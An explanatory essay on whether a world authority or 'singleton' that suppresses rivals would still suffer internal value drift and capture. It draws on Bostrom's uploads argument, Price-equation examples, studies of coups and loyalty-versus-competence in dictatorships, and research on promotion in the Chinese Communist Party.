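# Drift and capture inside a central authority that suppresses competition

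## What is the argument that selection moves inside the ruling institution?

A central authority is an institution strong enough to prevent rivals from arising in its domain and to enforce limits on competition there. A ruling party can be one in its country, and a world government would be one for the whole planet. Some writers on the long-term future think humanity may eventually need a central authority over the whole planet, because unchecked competition could destroy much of what people value. Critics reply that competition would continue inside the authority. People would compete for its offices, factions would fight over its policy, and after enough generations the people in charge might no longer want what the founders wanted. Internal drift is any such unplanned change in an institution's working values.

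### Value erosion

In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Dafoe (2020) calls the loss that worries the first group "value erosion". When competition is intense and upholding a value hurts performance, each competitor has a reason to give it up. Dafoe suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy and relative equality.

He traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose examples are more extreme. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines a world of uploads, human minds that run as software after a scanner has recorded the structure of a brain. An upload can copy itself almost at once and the copy needs no childhood, so the population might double in days. Some uploads keep old human pastimes such as music, jokes, sport and friendship, while others work without a break. The workers earn more, so they can pay for more copies, and the copies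 share their taste for work. The workers come to outnumber the hobbyists, even if nobody attacks or dislikes the hobbyists.

A slightly faster growth rate is enough for workers to outnumber hobbyists. Suppose, for illustration, that hobbyists start with 99 per cent of the population and double every eleven days, while workers double every ten. The ratio of workers to hobbyists then doubles every 110 days, and after about four years the workers make up 99 per cent. The hobbyists might die out, or survive as a shrinking fraction that owns a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Bostrom counts the second outcome as a disaster too, since the workers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives.

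He claims only that we have no strong reason to think evolution will go this way or to think it won't, and that the comfort of the last two centuries is poor evidence either way. Incomes have been able to grow faster than population because humans reproduce slowly and mostly don't want as many children as they could have. Uploads could reproduce quickly, and selection would favor those that wanted more copies of themselves.

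### Why a singleton

If things are heading towards erosion, Bostrom sees two ways to stop it. The first is to prevent the all-work type from ever appearing, which he thinks fails as a main strategy. Error-correcting codes could eliminate copying mistakes, but new characters also come from learning, mental enhancement and the mixing of parts of different minds. The all-work type also exists already, since some people alive today would happily give up leisure for an advantage. The second is to change which way of life succeeds. An authority could tax the all-work way of life and subsidise the alternative, so that hobbyists always have some niche in which they do well.

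A country that tried this alone would be taxing its most productive members. Its neighbours would grow faster and eventually overtake it, unless its government foresaw this and dropped the policy first. Selection, in Bostrom's words, "would simply reemerge at a higher level", among countries instead of among uploads. His answer is an authority with no others of the same rank, so that there is no higher level at which it could be selected against for choosing leisure over output.

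Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls such an order a singleton, which he defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful and friendly machine, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. The inhabitants can pursue their own separate aims, as citizens of a liberal state do now. But a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

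A singleton may not be the only remedy. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* also allows for strong coordination among several powers or a strong advantage for defenders. The objection does not depend on settling this, because it concerns what happens after a singleton like Bostrom's is in place.

### The condition inside

Bostrom writes that, to be stable, a singleton must not only remove outside rivals but also regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution can arise. He expects this to take much the same tools as before: separate tax codes for the two types of agent, and perhaps a ban on creating the most dangerous ones. The 2005 note makes this condition part of the definition of a singleton, which must be able to prevent internal threats as well as external ones.

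If a singleton can by definition prevent internal threats, no singleton ever falls to one. This answer to the objection is true but doesn't help much, because it leaves open whether any institution people could actually build would meet the definition, or would still meet it after its founders died.

The condition also protects less than Bostrom's argument needs. It protects a constitution, which can stay in force word for word while the people who interpret it come to want different things from it. Somebody also has to set the tax that keeps the hobbyists alive. Other people want that office, and Bostrom's tax codes apply to the governed population, not to the contest for the office.

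Tomasik comes close to making this argument in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* He argues that even if future agents cooperated and formed a world government, its values would keep evolving as the make-up of the society beneath it evolved. A society's goals are hard to keep fixed if they emerge from many interacting parts. The essay *One Big Orgainsm* gives a biological version of the argument, in which a single dominant organism that wanted to end natural selection would still have to control evolution among its symbionts, the smaller creatures that live in and on it.

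### The objection in premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A central authority has a limited number of offices that carry power over its policy.
2. People, factions or AI systems compete for those offices.
3. The winners differ on average from the losers in what they value.
4. Values pass imperfectly from one generation of office-holders, or one version of an AI system, to the next.

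Therefore the authority's working values will change over time in ways that nobody planned, even if it has no rival outside.

The first premise seems to hold for anything resembling a government. Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code is the hard case, since it has no capital or cabinet. But the code works only if people monitor compliance and decide who has broken it, and those roles also carry power.

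The second premise may become more secure once the outside rivals are gone. In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson says that one cost of large-scale government is a weaker external threat, which leaves politics freer to turn to internal conflict and rent seeking (pursuing income through political favour instead of production). He gives no measurements there, so the mechanism is plausible but not yet established. The premise would fail at the top if a single machine held the highest office for ever, but it could still hold among whatever the machine delegates to.

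The argument depends most on the third premise. Selection is change in a population that happens because some variants persist or spread more than others, and here the population is the people in office. If a lottery filled every post, the winners would on average have the same values as the candidates, and there would be no selection. Selection requires that holding a value affects the odds of winning. For instance, an official who will falsify a harvest report might rise faster than one who refuses. The Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology, makes this exact. The premise also fails if everyone already agrees, as in another of Bostrom's singletons, which forms when all advanced cultures converge on the same values.

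The fourth premise is that values are passed on imperfectly, which gives selection new variety to act on. If they were passed on perfectly, selection would stop once it had used up the variety among the founders. Bostrom uses this premise in his own case against leaving things to the market. He says that the values of the first population will last only if its members never die and never change their minds, or else pass their values on undiluted. Any change in one direction must be offset by an equal change back. He was writing about the population at large, but the same reasoning applies to officials.

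Even a small risk at each handover adds up. If each handover independently has a 1 per cent chance of altering the core values, the chance that they survive a hundred handovers intact is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Bostrom proposes that in a singleton spreading through space, every colony must want to obey the basic law and must pass that wish on, with checks that get stricter as technology improves, so that the chance of defection approaches zero. But approaching zero is not quite enough. If the chance of failure at the nth handover is 1/(n+1), it approaches zero, but the chance of surviving every handover is still zero. If it is 1/(n+1)², the chance of surviving them all is one half. The checks therefore have to improve quickly, and undetected failures have to be rare from the start.

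### Four kinds of change

The premises describe selection for office, but people who press the objection often have other things in mind as well. Suppose an authority's founders protected leisure by taxing non-stop work, and two centuries later the tax is gone. Selection for office is one possible explanation, and it should be distinguished from the others.

A ruling institution can change by luck. In the narrow sense, drift is change through chance copying or turnover that no advantage drives. Suppose a nine-member council is split five to four in favor of a tax, and each new generation of members copies the views of randomly chosen predecessors. Eventually all nine members will hold the same view, and there is a four-in-nine chance that it will be the view that began in the minority. Drift works faster in small bodies than in large ones, and supreme bodies tend to be small.

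Alternatively, the promotion system could have led the authority to abolish the tax without anyone planning it. The authority judged its officials by economic output. Officials who privately thought leisure was a waste of time got better results, and after some decades they filled the senior posts. A bigger council would not have prevented this, because the bias came from the criterion for promotion.

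Capture happens when a faction, an enforcement arm or an outside interest gains control of an institution and uses it for its own ends. In the example, the owners of firms that run on non-stop work might get their own people into the tax office, or the tax police might discover that they can dictate to the council. Unlike drift, capture is intended, and it can happen within a year. Bostrom similarly warns that the all-work agents might rob the others through a coup, or more quietly by influencing governments to pass laws in their favour. He uses this danger to argue against a free market in values. But a central authority concentrates the power to pass such laws, which makes it worth capturing.

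Finally, the council might have changed its mind for good reasons. Perhaps it held hearings, learned that the tax was hurting the people it was meant to help, and found a better way to protect them. Because this revision is deliberate and follows reflection, it isn't internal drift. Tomasik includes this exception in his definition of goal preservation, under which an agent prevents its goals from changing except perhaps where its current goals approve of the change.

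The case for welcoming this kind of revision is strong. An authority without rivals that could never correct its founders' mistakes would impose them on everyone for as long as it lasted. Tomasik remarks that medieval European peasants might be horrified by modern irreligion and gender equality. Most people now would not want an institution to have frozen those peasants' values in place, so not every change in an authority's values should count as a failure.

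Revision is easier to define than to distinguish from the rest. Bostrom suggests a "safety pact", in which you give agents you trust the power to reverse a change in yourself if they believe you would not have approved of it beforehand. An upload might appoint an earlier copy of itself, and an institution could try something similar with a court or a council of elders. But the judges would then hold offices worth competing for, and all four premises would apply to them. A faction that had captured the court would presumably also call its programme reform.

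### Speed and direction

Even if the premises are true of some authority, it doesn't follow that the authority is worse than the competition it suppressed, or even that its founders should mind very much. Both depend on the speed and direction of internal drift.

The speed of drift inside an authority matters because Bostrom's alternative, open competition among uploads, needed only about four years in the arithmetic above to push the hobbyists to the margin. An authority whose values held for five centuries would be an enormous improvement on that, whatever happened to it afterwards. But drift should be measured in handovers as well as years. If each reign lasts twenty years, a monarchy takes about two thousand years to go through a hundred handovers. An AI administrator (an AI system that carries out or decides policy in place of human officials) would take little more than eight years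 if a new version replaced it every month.

History can supply rates of drift and capture for human institutions, but no singleton has ever existed. Every empire, party and church on record had neighbours or competitors, so outside pressure may have caused part of any change in its values.

The direction of selection is the less obvious of the two questions. Competition among uploads rewards output, but competition for office rewards whatever the people making the appointments favor, which could be nearly anything. An authority might keep protecting leisure while its officials become less honest. Hanson's *Dangers of Competent Governance* raises the possibility that stronger government, by letting places function with less competition, would let their cultures drift further into dysfunction. Selection can also prevent an institution from changing. If a priesthood promotes only the orthodox,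 the winners differ from the losers in their values, as the third premise requires, but that difference helps keep the institution as it is.

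## Why does selection continue when only one group is left?

The Price equation splits any change in the average of a trait in a population into a part that comes from competition between groups and a part that arises inside them. When only one group is left, the first part is zero, but the second usually isn't. George Price published the equation in 1970 and extended it to groups in 1972, in *Extension of Covariance Selection Mathematics*. Biologists mostly apply it to genes, but it holds for anything that comes in successive generations, including officials.

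### The equation for groups

Suppose several institutions govern a region. Each official is either public-minded or a careerist who puts promotion first, and officials recruit successors who take after them. A round is one complete turnover of officials. For each institution:

- Z is the share of its officials who are public-minded.
- ΔZ is the change in that share by the next round.
- W is its growth factor, the number of officials it will have next round for each one it has now.

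Z̄ and W̄ are the averages of Z and W over all the institutions, weighted by size, and E( ) is the same kind of average. The covariance of W and Z, Cov(W, Z), equals E(WZ) − W̄Z̄. It is positive if institutions with more public-minded officials tend to grow faster, and negative if they tend to grow more slowly.

An institution that grows by W while the average is W̄ multiplies its share of all officials by W/W̄. Meanwhile its public-minded share becomes Z + ΔZ. The new overall average is therefore E(W(Z + ΔZ))/W̄. Subtracting the old average leaves E(WZ)/W̄ − Z̄ + E(WΔZ)/W̄, and by the definition of covariance this is

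change in Z̄ = Cov(W, Z)/W̄ + E(WΔZ)/W̄

Cov(W, Z)/W̄ is the between-group term, and E(WΔZ)/W̄ is the within-group term. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* has a shorter version that may be easier to remember. It sums, over the groups, the change in each group's share times its old value plus its new share times the change in its value.

The same equation applies one level down, with officials in place of institutions. Let w be the number of successors an official leaves, and let z be 1 for a public-minded official and 0 for a careerist. Within one institution, WΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz). Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the covariance "selection" and the rest "transmission". Selection is negative if careerists leave more successors. Transmission covers successors who differ from the officials who recruited them. It can also cover an official who stays in post but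 whose motives change, if we count that official as their own successor.

With one institution, W and Z each take a single value, so their covariance is zero. W cancels out of the within-group term, and the change in the average equals ΔZ, which combines the effects of selection among the members and transmission.

### Two institutions and a merger

Suppose institutions A and B have 100 officials each. In A, 80 per cent are public-minded, and in B, 40 per cent are. The rest are careerists. In both institutions, a careerist recruits 1.1 successors for every one that a public-minded official recruits, and a successor is always the same type as their recruiter. Public-minded officials make an institution work better, so each institution grows by a factor of 1 plus its public-minded share.

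| | Officials now | Public-minded now | Officials next round | Public-minded next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 (80%) | 180 | 141.2 (78.4%) |
| B | 100 | 40 (40%) | 140 | 52.8 (37.7%) |
| A and B together | 200 | 120 (60%) | 320 | 194.0 (60.6%) |
| A and B merged into one | 200 | 120 (60%) | 320 | 184.6 (57.7%) |

The public-minded share falls inside both institutions but rises overall, because A grows faster. The between-group term adds 2.5 percentage points (0.04/1.6), and the within-group term subtracts about 1.9.

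After a merger, the same 200 officials grow by the same factor of 1.6, but the public-minded share falls by 2.3 percentage points. The ratio of public-minded officials to careerists starts at 1.5 and each round divides it by 1.1, so after 28 rounds fewer than 10 per cent of officials are public-minded. By then the institution's growth factor has dropped from 1.6 to about 1.1, but this loss affects both types equally, so it doesn't change who gets promoted.

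Rivalry protects the separate institutions only briefly, though. If A and B continue as before, the overall share peaks at about 62.5 per cent after five rounds and is back below 60 by the ninth. By then B is too small for A's lead over it to matter much, and A is decaying too. Competition between groups keeps working only if new differences keep arising between them, for example because public-minded people found new institutions. A central authority that prevents rivals from arising removes that source of differences.

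The example also assumes that the better institution grows faster. Bostrom's case for a singleton rests on the opposite worry, that competition rewards whoever gives up what people value. If public-mindedness instead slows growth, so that each institution grows by a factor of 2 minus its public-minded share, then A grows by 1.2 and B by 1.6, and the overall share falls to about 55.2 per cent in one round. In a merged institution it falls only to 57.7 per cent, as before. Ending competition between institutions removes the between-group term, whether that term raises or lowers the public-minded share.

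Selection inside a single group can also favour conduct that is worse than ordinary selfishness. The anthropologist Henrich gives an example in his reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument against group selection. An animal finds a valuable resource and eats half of it, which is all it wants. It can let a random member of its group have the rest or leave it to rot. A selfish animal would be indifferent, since it gets the same meal either way. But if there is only one group, natural selection favours letting the food rot, because sharing it would help the animal's competitors. With several groups, according to Henrich, selection will often favour some sharing, and this can be true even if the groups mix at random every generation.

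Something similar could happen in an office. An official has a file that would help a colleague and could share it with no direct loss. If promotion depends on rank within the only institution, the official does better to withhold the file. The advantage is small in a large institution, because the colleague is only one competitor among many, so this kind of selection might be slow.

### Luck in small councils

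The figures so far leave out luck. Suppose neither type has an advantage, and at each full turnover of a council with N seats, every new member copies a randomly chosen predecessor. The council's diversity is the chance that two different members hold different views. Two new members have a 1/N chance of having copied the same predecessor and so agreeing. Otherwise they copied two different people, whose chance of disagreeing was the old diversity. Each turnover therefore multiplies diversity, on average, by 1 − 1/N. Diversity halves in about 4.5 turnovers with 7 seats and about 277 with 400 seats. If a turnover takes ten years, that is 45 years for the small council and nearly 2,800 for the large assembly.

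N here is the number of people whose views others copy, which may be much smaller than the number of seats. If 400 delegates take their views from seven party bosses, the assembly will lose diversity roughly as fast as a group of seven would. If one leader fills every seat with people who share his views, N is 1 and the diversity is gone in a single round.

A small council also weakens selection. Suppose four of seven members are public-minded and careerists have their usual 10 per cent advantage. By a standard approximation from population genetics, the careerists eventually take all seven seats about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent if they had no advantage. In a 400-seat assembly with the same starting split, they take over almost every time. Enlarging a ruling body therefore protects its founders against bad luck but makes any bias in promotion more likely to decide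 the outcome. Founders should want a large body at the top if they trust their promotion system, but might prefer a small one if they don't.

Luck also makes the record of a small council hard to interpret. *Natural Selection beyond Life*, a workshop report, notes that chance can inflate the covariance in the equation. If three careerists on a seven-seat council happen to leave five successors, the covariance between careerism and number of successors is positive, as it would be under selection for careerism, even if a lottery filled the seats. Gardner's remedy is to use each person's expected number of successors, averaged over everything that might have happened. A historian sees only what did happen, and would need many councils, or direct evidence about how they chose their members, to separate selection from luck.

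### Holding the inside still

Price showed that the selection part equals the slope of a straight line fitted to fitness against the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. Selection therefore stops if everyone has the same values, or if values make no difference to who succeeds. Gardner points out that the line doesn't have to fit well, because the result holds however complicated the real relationship is.

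The most direct way to stop selection is to prevent turnover. If the founders never die, retire or take on colleagues, each counts as their own single successor, so no founder's share of the group changes. They can still change their minds, so the transmission part remains.

Exact copying has the opposite gap, since it prevents changes in transmission but leaves selection in place. The merged institution's public-minded share fell despite exact copying, because careerists were copied more often than everyone else. The ability to copy AI systems exactly is therefore only partly reassuring. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) gives a version of the equation for firms in which human and AI members have separate within-group terms, with further terms for how the two affect each other. An authority with a mixed staff might then be stable among its human officials while selection continued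 among its AI systems, or the other way round.

Choosing officials by lot makes the slope zero on average. If the lottery draws on the officials' own protégés, the council's values can still drift by chance. If it draws on the whole public, errors don't accumulate from one round to the next, but the council will follow any change in the public's values. A small council can also end up with a careerist majority by chance. When 60 per cent of the public is public-minded, this happens about 29 per cent of the time with seven seats and practically never with 400.

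Internal policing can also cancel the careerists' advantage. If inspectors remove one in eleven careerists before those careerists recruit anyone, the average careerist leaves 1.1 × 10/11 = 1 successor. If the inspectors also wrongly remove 5 per cent of the public-minded, they must catch about 14 per cent of the careerists to cancel the advantage. Inspectors can remove only the careerists they detect, so over time they may select for careerists who are good at looking honest.

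An authority could also reward public-minded conduct. Bostrom proposes taxes and subsidies to change which way of life succeeds, and an authority could apply the same idea to its own staff. If a new promotion rule lets public-minded officials leave 1.2 successors for every 1.1 that careerists leave, the same selection that ruined the institution would repair it by raising the public-minded share from 60 per cent to above 90 in 21 rounds.

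### Who maintains the rules

Somebody has to keep that promotion rule in force. Suppose the officials vote on it every round, with the public-minded in favour and the careerists against. At 60 per cent, the public-minded can pass the rule, which then increases their majority. If they delay, they have only four rounds to act, because without the rule their share falls to 50.6 per cent after four rounds and 48.2 per cent after five, and from then on they lose the vote. The rule can protect a public-minded majority, but it can't restore one that has already been lost. If a seven-seat council holds the vote and splits four to three in favour, the rule can be repealed as soon as a careerist happens to replace one public-minded member.

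Giving the rule to a separate court or inspectorate has the same problem as Bostrom's safety pact, because people would compete for those offices too.

A rule may not need a designated enforcer, though, if everyone enforces it on everyone else. Officials might shun any colleague who takes bribes, and anyone who fails to shun the bribe-taker. Henrich notes that a group can settle into a stable equilibrium in which the net effect of selection among its members is zero. The Price equation allows this because its within-group term can be zero as well as negative. So having only one group doesn't guarantee decay or even change.

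But stable conduct can still be bad. According to Henrich, models show that reputation can sustain a wide range of behaviour, cooperative or not, and societies differ greatly in what earns a good name. Diners in the United States are nearly obliged to tip 10 per cent or more, which would seem strange in Japan. By the same mechanism, officials might shun whoever refuses a bribe. Many norms would be stable once established, so something else has to explain which one a group has. Economists call this an equilibrium selection problem. Henrich's answer is cultural group selection, in which groups whose norms serve them well outcompete the others, and their norms spread. A lone authority can't benefit from this process, because if it settles on a bad norm, no better-run neighbour will overtake it.

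### The limits of the equation

The Price equation is true by definition, so it can't predict how fast an institution will change. The critic Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's joke that a team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know that. The reply seems fair here, because the equation directs attention to who leaves successors and how faithfully they copy. But the 1.1 in the example is invented, and real rates have to come from evidence about real institutions.

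The equation alone was also not enough to run the example for 28 rounds. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* explains that when a population has only two types, the average determines the whole distribution, so one can compute round after round. Officials hold many values to different degrees, so extending the calculation to them requires further assumptions about how those values are distributed.

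The between-group term alone also doesn't show that competition between groups caused anything. Suppose public-minded officials are better recruiters, and each leaves two successors wherever they work, while each careerist leaves one. A and B grow by 1.8 and 1.4, as in the first example, so the between-group term is again 2.5 points. But the overall share now rises from 60 to 75 per cent whether or not the institutions merge. A merger only moves the 2.5 points from the between-group term to the within-group term. In the first example, a merger changes the outcome because public-minded officials help everyone in their institution, including careerists. Whether a central authority loses anything by suppressing its rivals depends on whether public-minded officials in real institutions also help their colleagues in this way.

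### The dispute over group selection

Biologists have argued for decades about how often selection between groups matters. Martins and Nomura (2026) recount the history in *Beyond formal equivalence*. Up to the 1960s, biologists often explained behaviour by its benefit to the group or the species. George Williams and John Maynard Smith then argued that selection among individuals could usually explain the same facts. They held that group selection could outweigh individual selection only if groups were small and closely related, with little migration between them, and whole groups died out or multiplied at different rates. Otherwise, selfish members would spread through the generous groups.

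The idea returned from the 1970s onward as multilevel selection, partly through Price's equation. In *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two meanings of the term. The first involves counting individuals who live in groups, as in the example of A and B. The second involves counting the groups themselves as they split, collapse and found new ones. In this second sense, a lone authority can still collapse, but there is no better version to replace it.

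Much of the remaining dispute is about whether group selection differs from kin selection, which explains altruism by its benefits to relatives who carry the same genes. Gardner argues that both are ways of dividing up the same covariance, and that the long debate between them was largely over nothing. Of the 68 studies in Martins and Nomura's review that discussed the question in substance, only 12 accepted the equivalence without qualification, and three rejected it. The other 53 made it depend on the case, or accepted the mathematics but denied that the two explanations are the same. One author classified all the studies, so the counts may not be exact. A related debate is about how widely Hamilton's rule applies. In its classical form, the rule says that selection favours altruism when the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the cost to the altruist. *The general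 version of Hamilton's rule* argues that this debate has lasted so long because the two sides mostly argue about whether versions of the rule are correct, and not about whether their terms are also meaningful.

For human institutions, the more relevant dispute is about culture. According to Henrich, Pinker thinks people cooperate on a large scale because instincts that evolved in small groups misfire among strangers, and because they care about their reputations. Henrich replies with experiments in which people from many societies divided money and could punish unfair offers. People from larger, more market-based societies were fairer and more willing to punish. If Pinker were right, people in small face-to-face communities should have been at least as fair and as willing to punish. Henrich also cites a study by Coren Apicella and colleagues that measured willingness to cooperate in 17 camps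 of Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. By his account, it varied much more between camps than within them.

The experiments count against Pinker's explanation, but they don't show that competition between groups produced the fairness. The Hadza result shows only that camps differ in how cooperative they are, which selection between camps requires. We would need separate evidence that the more cooperative camps grew faster or that other camps copied them.

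The case for internal drift doesn't depend on who is right in this dispute, because it concerns the within-group term, and neither side denies that selection happens inside groups. But the dispute does affect how much a central authority loses by having no rivals. If the sceptics are right and selection between groups is usually weak, then institutions with rivals were already drifting in much the same way, and the authority loses little by suppressing them. If Henrich is right, competition between groups has done much to make large-scale cooperation possible, and an authority without rivals would lose that help. Hanson's worry that whole cultures drift once competition between them weakens also depends on something like Henrich's view.

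## Who rises when power changes hands inside the institution?

Nobody has measured how large an advantage careerists have in a real government. But historians and political scientists know a good deal about how rulers fall, whom rulers appoint and which officials get promoted.

### How dictators lose office

Dictators have more to fear from their colleagues than from the public. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik traced how dictators worldwide left office between 1946 and 2008. Roughly two thirds lost power by non-constitutional means, such as a coup, revolt or invasion. Regime insiders, including ministers, army officers and security chiefs, carried out 205 of these 303 removals, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings accounted for 32, public pressure to democratise for 30, assassinations for 20 and foreign intervention for 16.

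Insiders brought down a little under half of the dictators in the sample (two thirds of two thirds), about six times as many as popular uprisings did. Other datasets give different totals, presumably because researchers disagree about who counts as a leader and what counts as a coup. According to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on coups, coups account for more than half of about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015 in one dataset, while another lists 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024.

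These figures support the premise that people inside an authority compete for its offices, sometimes violently. They are weaker evidence about values, because a general who ousts another may keep all of his policies. Foreign governments also encouraged some of the coups, which could not happen to an authority with no neighbours.

### Why rulers appoint mediocre subordinates

A ruler who expects betrayal from colleagues has an incentive to appoint less able subordinates, because able ones are more dangerous. This is called the loyalty–competence trade-off. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin with the first formal model of this trade-off in autocracies, which they published in 2011 as *Dictators and Their Viziers*.

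In one model, a dictator hires a vizier, or chief minister. Enemies who want the dictator's place may try to win the vizier over, but only some are strong enough to succeed. A competent vizier is better at telling which ones are. Viziers are self-interested, and the dictator cannot bind himself to keep his promises to them.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why a competent vizier is dangerous. Suppose 30 per cent of challengers are strong. A vizier who stays loyal keeps a post worth 1 to him. If he joins a strong challenger, the plot succeeds and he gets 2. If he joins a weak one, the plot fails and he dies, which is worth 0. So he does better by joining whenever he thinks the challenger is more likely than not to be strong.

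If 30 per cent of challengers are strong, a vizier who can't tell which ones they are will always stay loyal, since he knows that most are weak. If he can always tell, he will join every strong challenger, and each will overthrow the dictator. If his judgement is right 80 per cent of the time, 63 per cent of the challengers he takes to be strong really are (0.24 out of 0.38), so he joins them. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time, the figure is 39 per cent, and he stays loyal even when a challenger looks strong. At 70 per cent, a challenger who looks strong is equally likely to be strong or weak, so a dictator who wants guaranteed loyalty can't hire a vizier with better judgement than that.

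A weaker dictator can safely hire only a less competent vizier. If 45 per cent of challengers are strong, the vizier can be right at most 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. If only 10 per cent are strong, the limit rises to 90 per cent. Egorov and Sonin similarly conclude that weak and vulnerable dictators are especially likely to give up competence for loyalty.

The dictator cannot easily solve this with money or threats, because a reward for loyalty is worth something only if he pays it after the danger has passed, and he can punish treason only if he survives. A competent vizier betrays the dictator when he expects the dictator not to survive, so the threat of execution mostly deters viziers who are unsure of their own judgement. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are working on a model of the same relationship over time, in which the right-hand man can try to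 replace the dictator in a coup. Repeated dealings may matter here, because people sometimes keep a promise today so that others will trust them tomorrow.

In a later model, Egorov and Sonin add repression. Repression makes a ruler's overthrow less likely but worse for him if it happens, so he puts even more weight on loyalty when choosing subordinates. Because they are less competent, they are less able to prevent a disastrous decision. Repression and bad decisions reinforce each other, and a ruler who has crushed his opponents may end up with worse ministers than one who still tolerates them.

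The trade-off selects against good judgement, perhaps even for poor judgement, and only indirectly for values. Founders should still worry about it, because the next ruler is often one of the current ruler's subordinates. If he chose them because they were unable to replace him, the institution will have weak candidates when he dies.

### When incumbents can veto change

Incompetent people can also stay in power without a frightened dictator to appoint them. *Political Selection and Persistence of Bad Governments* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2009) shows that this can happen even if everyone knows exactly how able everyone else is. In the main version of its model, a society chooses a government of fixed size. Everyone outside the government wants it to be as competent as possible, but each person would rather hold office in a bad government than be left out of a good one. People are patient,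 so they consider where a change will eventually lead. Replacing the government requires enough votes from the population and the consent of some number of current members.

One example has nine people, ranked from 1 (the most able) to 9, with three in government and five votes needed for a change. Persons 4, 5 and 6 hold office at the start. The table shows the government that results, depending on how many government members must consent. The last column applies the same rules after person 4 improves and overtakes person 3.

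| Members who must consent | Lasting government | After 4 overtakes 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 1 | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |

The public installs the best government if no current member has to consent to a change, but a bad government can survive if the consent of any one member is required. Suppose nine people are numbered from most to least competent, and 4, 5 and 6 govern. Persons 4 and 5 might like to replace 6 with person 1. But person 1 would then consent to a government of 1, 2 and 3, which the public would also support, and 4 and 5 would lose their places. They foresee this and refuse to let person 1 in. By the same reasoning, even a government of 7, 8 and 9, the worst possible, can last for ever.

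If two members must consent, persons 4 and 5 replace person 6 with person 1, and the government improves. They can do this safely because person 1 can't remove them unless at least one of them agrees. If all three must consent, person 6 refuses and nothing changes. So adding a second veto helps but adding a third does harm, at least from this starting point. Acemoglu and colleagues think fear of further reform may explain why the regimes in Iran, Russia, Venezuela and Zimbabwe resisted bringing in competent technocrats.

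In the model, competence is only a ranking that all outsiders share, so it could equally stand for faithfulness to the founders' principles. A council that had abandoned those principles might then survive even if everyone outside wanted to restore them, because each member would veto a faithful newcomer for fear that admitting one would eventually lead to their own removal. The vetoes would also protect a faithful council from being replaced by a worse one, so they are an advantage only if the council is good when its members acquire them.

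The basic model, though, leaves out deaths, which remove vetoes. Acemoglu and colleagues note that random changes in who holds office can improve a government in the long run by breaking up a stable bad one, which might be an argument for choosing officials by lot, as the ancient Greeks did. They also compare juntas, in which any sufficiently large group of members can block a change, with monarchies, in which one or more people always keep their place. A monarchy may adapt better when circumstances change, because a king who can't lose his throne has less reason to fear an able minister.

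### Promotion in the Chinese Communist Party

The Chinese Communist Party is a useful test of these theories because it fills posts throughout a huge country and its officials' careers are well documented. After the 2017 party congress, the Central Committee had just under 400 members (including alternates), the Politburo above it had 25, and the Politburo Standing Committee had seven, according to *Experience vs. Connections* from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy. Since luck matters more in small bodies, the best evidence about selection comes from the Central Committee and the provinces.

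In *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) found no evidence that strong economic growth earned officials a higher party rank at any party congress since the reforms began. Factional ties to top leaders, education and the revenue that officials collected in their provinces all mattered. Using a new database of Central Committee members' biographies, they estimated each member's rank, which outsiders can observe only in part, and compared it with the member's record and connections. They conclude that promotion served the immediate needs of the regime and its leaders more than broad goals such as growth. Their results count against a well-known account that the party achieved growth by making officials compete to produce it and promoting the winners.

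Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim reached a different conclusion in *Political Selection in China* (2015). They studied provincial leaders, whose next promotion could take them into the national leadership, and counted them as connected if they had previously worked with a top politician. Strong economic growth improved the promotion chances of connected officials more than those of unconnected ones. They suggest that connections make junior officials loyal, so top leaders can promote competent ones without risking their own positions, which is a way around the vizier problem. This explanation also fits their finding that the effect was stronger when the provincial leader was much younger than the top politician, since a young official has more time to wait.

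The two studies may disagree less than they seem to about whether growth matters, because they used different groups of officials and different measures of success. If growth helps only connected officials, and one official in five is connected, the average effect across all officials is a fifth of the effect on connected ones and much easier to miss. The level of government also matters. *Are Factions Self-Enforcing Contracts* (2016) reports that earlier research found some correlation between growth and promotion in the provinces, and firmer evidence that growth is rewarded at lower levels, though not always with promotion. Other studies it summarises give more weight to factional ties or similarity of background than to growth.

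*Are Factions Self-Enforcing Contracts* describes these ties as an exchange. The patron helps the client get promotions and opportunities to make money, and the client implicitly agrees to side with the patron in struggles within the party, the greatest danger senior officials face. A client's prospects therefore depend on who wins those struggles. If the patrons favour different policies, a faction's victory can change policy at many levels at once.

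The studies measured ties, schooling, revenue and growth rather than values, so they do not show directly that values affect promotion. An ambitious official could hold any private opinion and still collect taxes or choose the right patron. But the results make it hard to believe that the party promotes people at random. They also suggest that the criteria can differ from the ones leaders announce, so an authority that wanted to preserve its founders' values would have to check whom it was promoting.

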